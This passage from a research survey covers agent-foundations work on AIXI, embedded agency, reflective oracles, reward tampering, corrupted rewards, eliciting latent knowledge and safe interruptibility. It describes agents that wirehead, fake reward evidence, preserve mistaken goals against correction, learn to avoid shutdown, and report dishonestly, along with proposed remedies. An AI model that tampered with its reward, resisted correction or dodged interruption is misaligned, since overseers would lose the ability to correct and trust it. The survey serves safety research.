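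Xia then suggests adding death to the hypotheses, either as a special symbol or as programs that halt. Rob replies that Solomonoff's weights favor shorter programs, and a program that reproduces everything the robot has seen and then adds an ending it has never seen is longer than one that continues. If the ending adds 20 bits, the program starts with about a millionth of its rival's weight. Rob compares the robot to someone who has had several strange accidents with a toaster but wouldn't conclude from them that the next slice of toast will end the universe.

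Rob overstates the case when he says death isn't among AIXI's hypotheses at all. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the theory uses probabilities that can add up to less than 1, because the interaction may stop at some point. AIXI can therefore give some probability to the interaction ending. That probability may not be realistic, since no agent has data from its own death.

Xia's strongest argument is that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, so if some other program reasons better about physical bodies, AIXI should come to rely on its predictions. Rob replies that AIXI ranks programs only by their length and how well they match past observations. A program that predicts that a falling anvil will destroy the robot and a shorter one that doesn't may fit everything the robot has seen so far equally well. Their predictions first differ when the anvil falls, which is too late for the robot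 to learn from.

Less drastic damage is easier to learn about. Xia points out that a robot with a dead motor can discover that its commands do nothing. An AIXI spread over several machines could learn more, because each time one broke it would lose the ability to see and act in that place. Rob doubts that it would correctly infer what would happen if it lost them all. People who believe in an afterlife know that brain damage impairs thinking, yet some still expect the brain's total destruction to free the mind.

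Some critics claimed less than Rob did. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, the critic was concerned that AIXI leaves out something important and that better and better approximations of it would not be enough to produce general AI, but did not claim that Solomonoff's updating rule cannot learn such facts. The defender didn't dispute the critic's concern.

### Embedding the agent's memory and code

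The school had published the strong version of the objection in 2012. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring wrote that AIXI cannot predict changes to its own source code and memory "even in principle". Their example was people updating the agent to give it new sensors. They also warned that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its hardware or memory. The paper followed from their work on mortal agents the year before.

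Orseau and Ring treated memory separately in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. In their framework, the environment's output at each step becomes the agent's entire memory at the next. A memory is true if it holds one action and one observation for every step so far, and if each memory extends the previous one without changing it; otherwise it is counterfeit.

An agent can detect some counterfeit memories by checking whether it would have taken the actions it remembers, but the environment can tamper with its memory indefinitely without failing this test. Suppose that after every ten new steps, the environment deletes the last five and changes the final remaining observation. Every remembered action is still one the agent would have taken. After 1,000 steps, the environment has tampered with the memory 100 times, and the agent remembers only 500 steps.

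A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that an environment could still fool a reward-seeking or prediction-seeking agent infinitely often, because such an agent's behaviour can become predictable, which lets the environment construct a false past that fits. They argue that it could fool a knowledge-seeking agent only finitely many times, since nothing can consistently predict what that agent will do.

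They also prove that random behaviour sometimes beats any fixed rule. In their example, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. It records the agent's first action in that state, and afterwards gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. An agent with a fixed rule always does the same thing in the same state, so it never gets a reward. With two actions, an agent that tosses a coin gets an average of 0.5 per step. AIXI is deterministic, so it is no longer the best possible agent once its memory is part of the world. They add that changing an advanced AI's memory might be an especially effective way to change its behaviour.

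*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* goes further, in two stages. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, but an outside computer with no limits still runs the code. For a space-time-embedded agent, the environment does the computing too, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as the world provides. Its value is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

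Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and ρ is an estimate of how the world develops. The utility function u scores the history of that part of the world, and γ_t sets how much step t counts. The formula has no separate actions or observations, and no "max". The only choice is the programmers' choice of the initial program π₁, which must not exceed a fixed length. The best agent is the program with the highest value.

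Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. An agent is a block of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards, so the best starting block is the one whose heart survives longest on average. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best block might have to detect and avoid them, although nobody has explicitly programmed it to.

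This definition covers anvils, repairs and upgrades, because all are events in the world that ρ describes. But it only ranks programs from the outside and doesn't explain how a program could reason well about itself. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they sidestep that question. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the extreme version is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

MIRI's researchers then took up the question. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), they thought Orseau and Ring's framework fit the real world better than the traditional one, but found that an agent can run into problems of self-reference if it treats its future selves as ordinary parts of the world. In one model based on formal logic, a simple approach let the agent put off an important task forever. The full paper, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time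 Embedded Intelligence*, appeared in conference proceedings that Orseau co-edited.

### The grain of truth problem

AIXI also has trouble with other agents like itself. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so a world that contains a second AIXI matches none of them. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor's 2015 conference slides, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, describe AIXI as part of the closest thing to a definition of optimal learning in the real world, but call its inability to consider equally powerful systems a "pretty fundamental flaw".

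Game theorists had met a similar difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game, each playing the best response to their beliefs about the others' strategies. They proved that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if each initially gives some probability to the strategies the others really use. This condition is called the grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe the others' strategies come from that set.

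*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They choose from a set of strategies that each cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. If the set is expanded to include tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may then be outside it.

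Adding the missing strategy to the set doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that if player 2 starts to consider player 1's best strategy possible, player 2's own best strategy changes. Player 1 then has to consider that new strategy, which changes player 1's best response, and so on. The set has to be large enough from the start to contain the agents that reason about it. Hutter listed this as an open problem for universal AI in 2009.

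### How a reflective oracle avoids the paradox

The solution uses a device from MIRI. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described a reflective oracle, an imaginary helper that answers questions about programs that toss coins and can consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. Leike and colleagues state the rules as follows:

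$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0$$

Here λ is the probability that T, with access to the oracle O, outputs the given digit. O(T, x, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 (yes). When neither rule applies, the oracle may answer at random.

That freedom avoids the paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle says yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 0.5, the program would usually output 0, so the oracle would always have to say no, and q would be 0. If q were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to say yes, and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 0.5, and the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability.

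The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5 it can give either answer, which in effect assigns the missing 0.2 to one output or the other. Every program's output probabilities then add up to 1, and Leike and colleagues can build a Bayesian mixture over all the programs, as Hutter did for AIXI.

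An agent can use the oracle to pick its actions. For two actions α and β with values between 0 and 1, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is more than 0.5. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes α. If the two are worth exactly the same, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

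### What the 2016 paper proves

The main theorem is that an agent that plans optimally over this mixture can run on a machine with the oracle, so the agent belongs to the class of things it can reason about. Its possible worlds, unlike AIXI's, include some that contain other agents of equal power. In any such world, the agents also have strategies that are each optimal given the others.

The second result, from Leike and colleagues, is that one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's true answers, though nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Their program lists the possible questions and gives rough answers to the first few. It checks those answers for consistency, then adds more questions and more precision, and goes back whenever it reaches a dead end. By contrast, Leike and Hutter had proved in *On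 the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI isn't limit computable, although a version allowed to be slightly less than optimal is.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play when the agents don't know the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could do better by switching. But it will never switch if its prior gives a very high probability that any change would lead to zero reward forever. Leike and colleagues show that suitable priors can keep both players in this pattern forever.

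Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. This makes it explore enough to escape bad priors. If every agent does this in an unknown computable environment, the probability that each one is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1.

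### New theorems in 2025

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) identifies a gap in this solution. Its co-authors include Leike and Taylor, two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper. That paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, so it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. The new paper adds a mixture over the class of strategies that is itself in the class, and proves that ordinary Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium when they repeat a known game.

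Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. According to one, players can't learn to predict each other if someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff. Rational players randomise only when two actions have exactly the same value, and the random amounts break these ties. Wyeth and colleagues answer that arbitrary real-number payoffs lie outside their class, and that the oracle can make the values tie exactly. Their result therefore depends on a precision that no physical game has. They also concede that assuming all players share one oracle is hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

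The same paper also discusses Self-AIXI, which is more relevant to the anvil problem and was proposed in 2023 by researchers including Hutter. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle, whereas Self-AIXI learns to predict its own future actions. The 2023 paper assumed that the agent's real policy was among those it considered possible, and Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class for which this is true. An agent like this could learn that damage makes its later choices worse. But it would have no experience of a fatal accident before the first one, so the theorem doesn't ensure that it would avoid one.

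Wyeth and Hutter tested a simpler repair. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, so it treats both its actions and its observations as outputs of the world's program. Earlier authors, including Fallenstein and colleagues, had usually assumed that this approach fails, but nobody had proved it.

The proof uses a simple environment in which each observation copies the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct observations falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. The probability given by AIXI's mixture always stays above a fixed positive value, because the copying program keeps its weight. But these sequences are uncomputable and come from an imagined adversary. Joint AIXI might never choose one, so the proof doesn't show that it would fail in use. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns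 every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Its serious limitation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would treat its own improvement.

In November 2025 Meulemans and colleagues, a mostly Google team that included Hutter, published the most ambitious version. Each of their agents holds beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its choice is therefore evidence about what similar agents will do.

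Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which they each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks there is a 90% chance that its copy will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Classical game theorists treat the copy's choice as fixed and recommend defection. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether people should reason as this agent does, and a theorem about what such agents do won't settle the question.

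Meulemans and colleagues argue that the link between similar agents follows from preferring simple explanations. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so Solomonoff's prior gives it more weight. They prove that their agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each plays its best response given its beliefs about the universe and itself. To give the agents a grain of truth, they construct a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to the reflective oracle.

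### Where the ideas came from

The AIXI school raised the problem first, at least in formal publications. Orseau and Ring wrote in 2012 that AIXI cannot predict changes to its own code, and neither of their papers from that year cites Yudkowsky or his institute. *The Problem with AIXI* came later, since its notes cite work from 2013. It credits the argument to Yudkowsky but gives no date, so he may have made it before 2012 in a post or an email.

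The theorems in the 2016 paper depended on work from both groups. MIRI's oracle made possible a class of agents large enough to contain its own optimal members. Universal AI provided the mixture over all programs and the proof, by Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, that Thompson sampling eventually learns to act optimally. Leike wrote the paper as a student in Hutter's group, and his two co-authors worked at MIRI. The question came from Kalai and Lehrer's work in economics. The Reflective Universal Inductor suggests that MIRI's oracle isn't the only possible route, but Meulemans and colleagues call the oracle a landmark and build on the work that used it.

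## Corrupted rewards and reward tampering

Tom Everitt, Hutter's student in Canberra, looked for designs in which an agent gains nothing by interfering with its own reward, even if it knows how to. This was a narrower problem than developing a full theory of embedded agents. Between 2016 and 2021, he and his co-authors tried three kinds of mathematics, moving further from AIXI with each one.

### Reward as evidence

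*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt and Hutter, starts from a trade-off. Training an agent by reward is easy because people only have to judge its results, but a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to tamper with the reward sensor. Hibbard's utility functions give the agent less reason to do so, but someone has to write them in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world, which may be unreadable if the agent is a neural network. To get the advantages of both, Everitt and Hutter proposed that people still give rewards, but that the agent treat them as evidence about an unknown true utility function and try to maximise that function.

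Their model separates four quantities. The table shows them for a chess agent that has lost its game and rigged its sensor.

| Quantity | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| True utility function, u* | What the people in charge want | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| Inner reward, ř = u*(s) | The judge's honest verdict on the state s | −1 |
| Self-delusion function, d | What the agent's sensor does to the verdict | Turns every reward into 1 |
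| Observed reward, r = d(ř) | What the agent receives | 1 |

Treating reward as evidence doesn't by itself remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose the agent considers two utility functions possible. Both assign 0 to a neutral position, but u₁ assigns −1 to a loss and u₂ assigns 1. The agent correctly believes that u₁ is more likely, with probability 2/3. If it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1, the evidence will point entirely to u₂, since only u₂ rewards a loss. Under u₂ the loss is worth 1, while the neutral position is worth 0 under either function. The agent therefore loses on purpose and fakes the evidence that losing was the aim, much as the drone in Dewey's design rigged its question. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker does.

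Their remedy compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, allowing for any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability of the same reward according to the agent's beliefs about the true utility function. The two should agree if the sensor is honest, so the agent may take only actions that satisfy

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. In the chess example, B gives the rigged reward a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3, so the rule forbids the rigging. The rule permits losing with an honest sensor, but that is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3. The agent now prefers the neutral position.

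Under this rule, an action can't shift the agent's expected beliefs about the true utility function. The value of a permitted action a therefore simplifies to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's present belief in the utility function u. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so faking it gains nothing. The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk does. They adapted the principle from Armstrong's 2015 paper on value selection, so a central part of the solution came from outside the school.

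Designers don't have to foresee how the agent might tamper, but they must supply two distributions, B and C, that agree whenever the sensor reports the reward accurately. Everitt and Hutter left open how to construct such distributions in general. In a toy model with ten candidate utility functions, they could work out C from B using two states they knew to be free of tampering. Their theorem covers only one action followed by one reward. It also removes the agent's motive to tamper but doesn't rule out accidents. For example, in the neutral chess position, where both utility functions predict a reward of 0, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the rule.

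### Rewriting the goal

An agent might also change its goal instead of tampering with its sensor. In a companion paper on self-modification, Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter imagine a chess agent that plays through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of its future. Suppose it now wins 60% of its games, but would win only 10% if its utility no longer depended on winning.

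| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its later actions from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or later policy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | 0.6 | 0.1 |

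The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. In the worst case it then cares only about surviving to collect its score, like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, though it may make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Everitt and his co-authors prove that every later version of a realistic agent still acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals. The theorems limit that claim to agents that calculate in the realistic way.

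A realistic agent also protects a goal that its designers got wrong, and resists their attempts to correct it. If it learns its values by updating its utility function, it has a reason to switch off the learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. The paper grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series, and it cites MIRI's work on corrigibility for the problem of agents that resist correction.

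### Worlds with false rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg (2017) asked how well any agent can do when some of its rewards are false. Their examples include errors that the agent does nothing to cause. In one real case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In an imagined case, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They also include wireheading among their examples.

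The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. The function turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in uncorrupted states. The measure of failure is regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

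Without further assumptions, every agent can fail badly. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no agent's worst-case regret is less than half the largest regret that any agent could suffer. For every world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way. If it averages g per cycle in one world, it averages 1 − g in the other. Let M and m be the best and worst possible averages in the first world. The best in the mirror world is then 1 − m. The agent's regret is M − g in the first world and (1 − m) − (1 − g) = g − m in the mirror world, and

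$$(M-g)+(g-m)=M-m$$

so at least one of the two is half of M − m or more. The robot can't tell whether the high reward in the shower is false, or whether the low reward for baking a cake is.

Everitt and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because observed rewards carry no information about true ones if every kind of corruption is possible. They therefore assumed that at most q states are corrupt, and that designers may have made some states safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory.

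Even then, an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do as badly as one that maximizes observed reward. It has no way to learn which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state whose observed reward looks most promising, and that state may be corrupt. For n risky states, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments in which both agents have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per cycle in the long run, or 0.99 when n is 100. Value reinforcement learning also treated reward as evidence, so this result shows how much that approach depended on the extra condition that Everitt and Hutter imposed.

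### Checking one state from another

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can expose a false reward. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" learning, in which the agent can learn about a state's reward while in a different state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

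"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can check each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If q is two and the agent receives reports on the shower from five different states, at most two reports can be false, so the majority is right. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret per cycle can fall towards zero.

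Training methods differ in how well they meet this condition. People can give careful evaluations in the laboratory, where they trust the equipment. An agent that learns values from stories can hear about a state while in almost any other state. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a person's goals by watching them act, is less reliable because the person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues describe a two-state world where such an agent misreads the person's actions in the corrupt state, concludes that the person prefers that state, and stays there.

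The proof applies to errors that depend on where the agent is. If people have misjudged the shower itself, every report will contain the same mistake, so the majority will be wrong.

### Choosing at random among good options

If the agent has no other source of information, choosing less greedily can still limit the damage. Everitt and colleagues took this idea from Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, and thanked her for comments. MIRI's 2015 announcement of Taylor's paper on "quantilizers" gives the example of a machine that maximises its winnings on the stock market even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best fraction of the actions people might take, such as the top tenth. It is then at most ten times as likely as a person to take any given action, so a very rare and disastrous one remains fairly rare.

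In the simplest version for corrupted rewards, the agent visits every state, randomly picks one whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose there are 100 states, all equally easy to reach.

| States | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 corrupt | 1 | 0 |
| 18 honest | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 80 honest | Less than 0.9 | Same as observed |

A maximiser goes to a corrupt state and earns 0. An agent that picks at random among the top 20 has an 18 in 20 chance of an honest state, so it expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per cycle. An agent that knew which rewards were true would get 0.9. The random agent's result depends on the threshold and the number of corrupt states. An agent that picked among all 100 states would expect only 0.48 if the other 80 were worth 0.4 on average. With 18 corrupt states instead of 2, picking among all the states that show 0.9 or more would yield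 0.45 on average.

The general theorem sets the threshold at 1 − √(q/n) when at most q of the n states are corrupt. The regret per cycle is then at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

This comes to about 0.26 for two corrupt states in 100, and 0.06 for one in 1,000. The proof assumes that the agent can stay in any state and that good states are common. At least a tenth of the risky states, for instance, must have a true reward of 0.9 or more. These figures are also averages, and in the example one agent in ten settles in a corrupt state and earns no true reward from then on.

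Randomness helps because a maximiser seeks out the states where the reward is falsely high. But picking actions at random isn't enough, because if one action leads to a good state and dozens lead to a corrupt one, an agent that occasionally acts at random will still spend most of its time in the corrupt state. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states picks each half the time. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect an agent willing to give up that much score to be able to choose among many winning routes. A version for worlds where the agent can't stay in one place would need to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they consider it impractical.

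The proofs in this paper concern finite worlds of the kind mainstream reinforcement learning researchers study, and they use neither AIXI nor the universal prior. The remedies come partly from those researchers and partly from MIRI.

### Two kinds of tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Krakovna turned from false rewards in general to those an agent has a reason to cause. They divide reward tampering into two types, according to which part of the reward process the agent changes.

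In reward function tampering, the agent interferes with the program that computes the reward. It could rewrite the code, or influence the feedback that people use to update it. For example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might design its own update that always gives the maximum reward.

In input tampering, the agent feeds the program false information about the world without changing the program itself. For instance, a self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is another example.

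Reward hacking is broader than either type. The boat circling its lagoon exploited a score that didn't measure what its designers wanted, without changing the reward function or the information going into it.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent would want to tamper. These combine influence diagrams, which decision analysts had used for decades, with computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the utility or reward the agent tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow shows that one thing can affect another.

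Picture a square on the left for the agent's first action, A₁. One arrow runs from it to a circle, S₂, for the next state of the world. Another runs to a second circle, Θ₂, for the reward function that the computer will be running by then. Arrows from both circles meet at a diamond on the right, R₂, the next reward. The action can therefore affect the reward by two routes:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$$

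Designers want the agent to earn its reward through the state of the world. The route through Θ₂ is tampering.

An agent can have a reason to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a utility. *Agent Incentives*, a 2021 paper by Everitt, Carey and colleagues including Legg, develops criteria of this kind for several sorts of incentive. Such a path makes an incentive possible but not certain. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state has nothing to gain by changing it.

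The method is appealing partly because incentives help people predict a system's behaviour without fully understanding its inner workings, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. But somebody has to draw the causal diagram first, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the method descriptive because it takes that diagram as given. If the designers overlook a real route from the action to the reward, the agent will look safer in the diagram than it is.

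### Remedies and their costs

Everitt and colleagues compare remedies in a small grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip the signs of the rewards itself by stepping on two squares. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks, so after a correction the agent can get at most 1 per step. An ordinary reward-seeker sets both rewards to +1, brings in everything and gets 3 per step.

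One remedy is for the agent to judge every imagined future by its current reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at IDSIA, had proposed this for a machine that could rewrite all of its own code. If the agent foresees that a different function would change its later actions, it tries to preserve the one it has, as the realistic agent of 2016 does. If it instead plans as though its current function will determine all its later actions, it has no reason to influence later reward functions, because the diagram has no path from them to the reward it is maximising. Orseau and Armstrong had used the same technique to make agents safe to interrupt.

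Two other designs let the agent plan for corrections without steering them. In direct learning, the agent treats the reward function people intended as a hidden fact, and their feedback as evidence about it. In the counterfactual design, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function.

| Design | Behaviour in the grid | Main cost |
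|---|---|---|
| Current function, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Preserves the designers' mistakes |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Accepts correction and collects diamonds | Doesn't protect the function from accidents, and may undo its own earlier work |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds | Designers must specify correctly how feedback reveals what people want |
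| Counterfactual function | Predicts that the user would choose diamonds and collects them | May ignore a real correction that the harmless policy would not have prompted |

The last two designs can also take a lot of computation, and they leave the agent with a motive to seek more information, which could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. All four results assume that certain arrows are missing. One such assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent may gain by changing it to appear more cooperative.

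Input tampering needs other remedies. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera. A reward function that takes the agent's entire history of actions and observations as input could withhold reward once the agent had done this. In principle, such a function could be written to reward only one correct policy, but anyone who could write it could usually program the policy directly.

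Basing reward on the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard proposed, is more practical, since an agent that taped up the pictures wouldn't necessarily believe the diamonds are real. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs, and the agent may find some that the function interprets incorrectly. Further training can also change how the agent encodes its beliefs, so the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 might mean "probably a diamond" in one version of the agent and "probably a rock" in the next.

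Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, an agent would have no reason to tamper in either way if it had belief-based rewards and ignored future changes to its reward function. People would still have to choose a good reward function. Most of the remedies had appeared in earlier work by Schmidhuber, Hibbard, Armstrong, Orseau and researchers on inverse reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues added an account of which incentive each remedy removes, and under what assumptions.

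### The causal approach in 2025 and 2026

The recent causal work follows a collaboration that Everitt began several years earlier with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a now-closed research centre at Oxford. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls talking with Everitt at FHI in 2019 about Pearl's causal models. According to FHI, the two founded a working group in late 2020 to study incentives with such models.

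Their criterion has since helped to analyse a method for preventing multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow. The method in *MONA* (2025) credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which takes the longer term into account. In the diagram for an ordinary agent, paths run from each action through every later state and reward, so the agent may have a reason to control them all. For a MONA agent, those paths end at the current step.

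Everitt has also studied the reverse question of what an agent's behaviour reveals about the causal model it has learned. In 2024, he and Jonathan Richens proved that an agent able to adapt to changes in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, points out that the proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility directly. It excludes a sprinkler controller, for instance, whose decision affects its reward by changing how damp the lawn is. Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to such cases in 2025.

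Knowing that an agent has a causal model isn't enough to predict everything it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that a model of the world guides the agent, and derived bounds on how well its actions in new environments can be predicted from its past behaviour alone.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), by Friedl, Ward and colleagues including Everitt and Richens, applies causal influence diagrams to honesty. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem informally in 2021, asking how people can train an AI system to report what it knows about things they can't check. Suppose an engineer trains a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and every training label is right. The system could learn to give its own best judgement or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies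 would get perfect scores in training and differ only later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator would make mistakes outside training, no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest. The argument resembles the mirror worlds of 2017, in which the same observations fit two incompatible accounts of what people want. It doesn't rule out methods that also use feedback about the system's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide that feedback.

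## Agents that can be safely interrupted

Even with an accurate reward signal and a sensible task, an agent that people sometimes stop may learn to avoid the places where they stop it, or to disable the stop button, because being stopped reduces its reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau, by then at Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked out which learning methods have this problem and how to repair one that does. They assumed that the designers had chosen a correct reward function, so their results don't protect against wireheading or a badly specified goal.

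### A robot that learns to stay indoors

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and has a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. Trying to carry a box therefore has an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task.

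*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post that Orseau and Armstrong cite, shows that an obvious fix, deleting every episode in which someone stopped the robot, can backfire. In its example, action b is worth 1/2 and action a is worth 1/3, before discounting. Action a sometimes leads to a state where people always step in. Deleting those episodes leaves only a's better outcomes, so a appears to be worth 2/3. The agent therefore switches to a, and people have to interrupt it more often.

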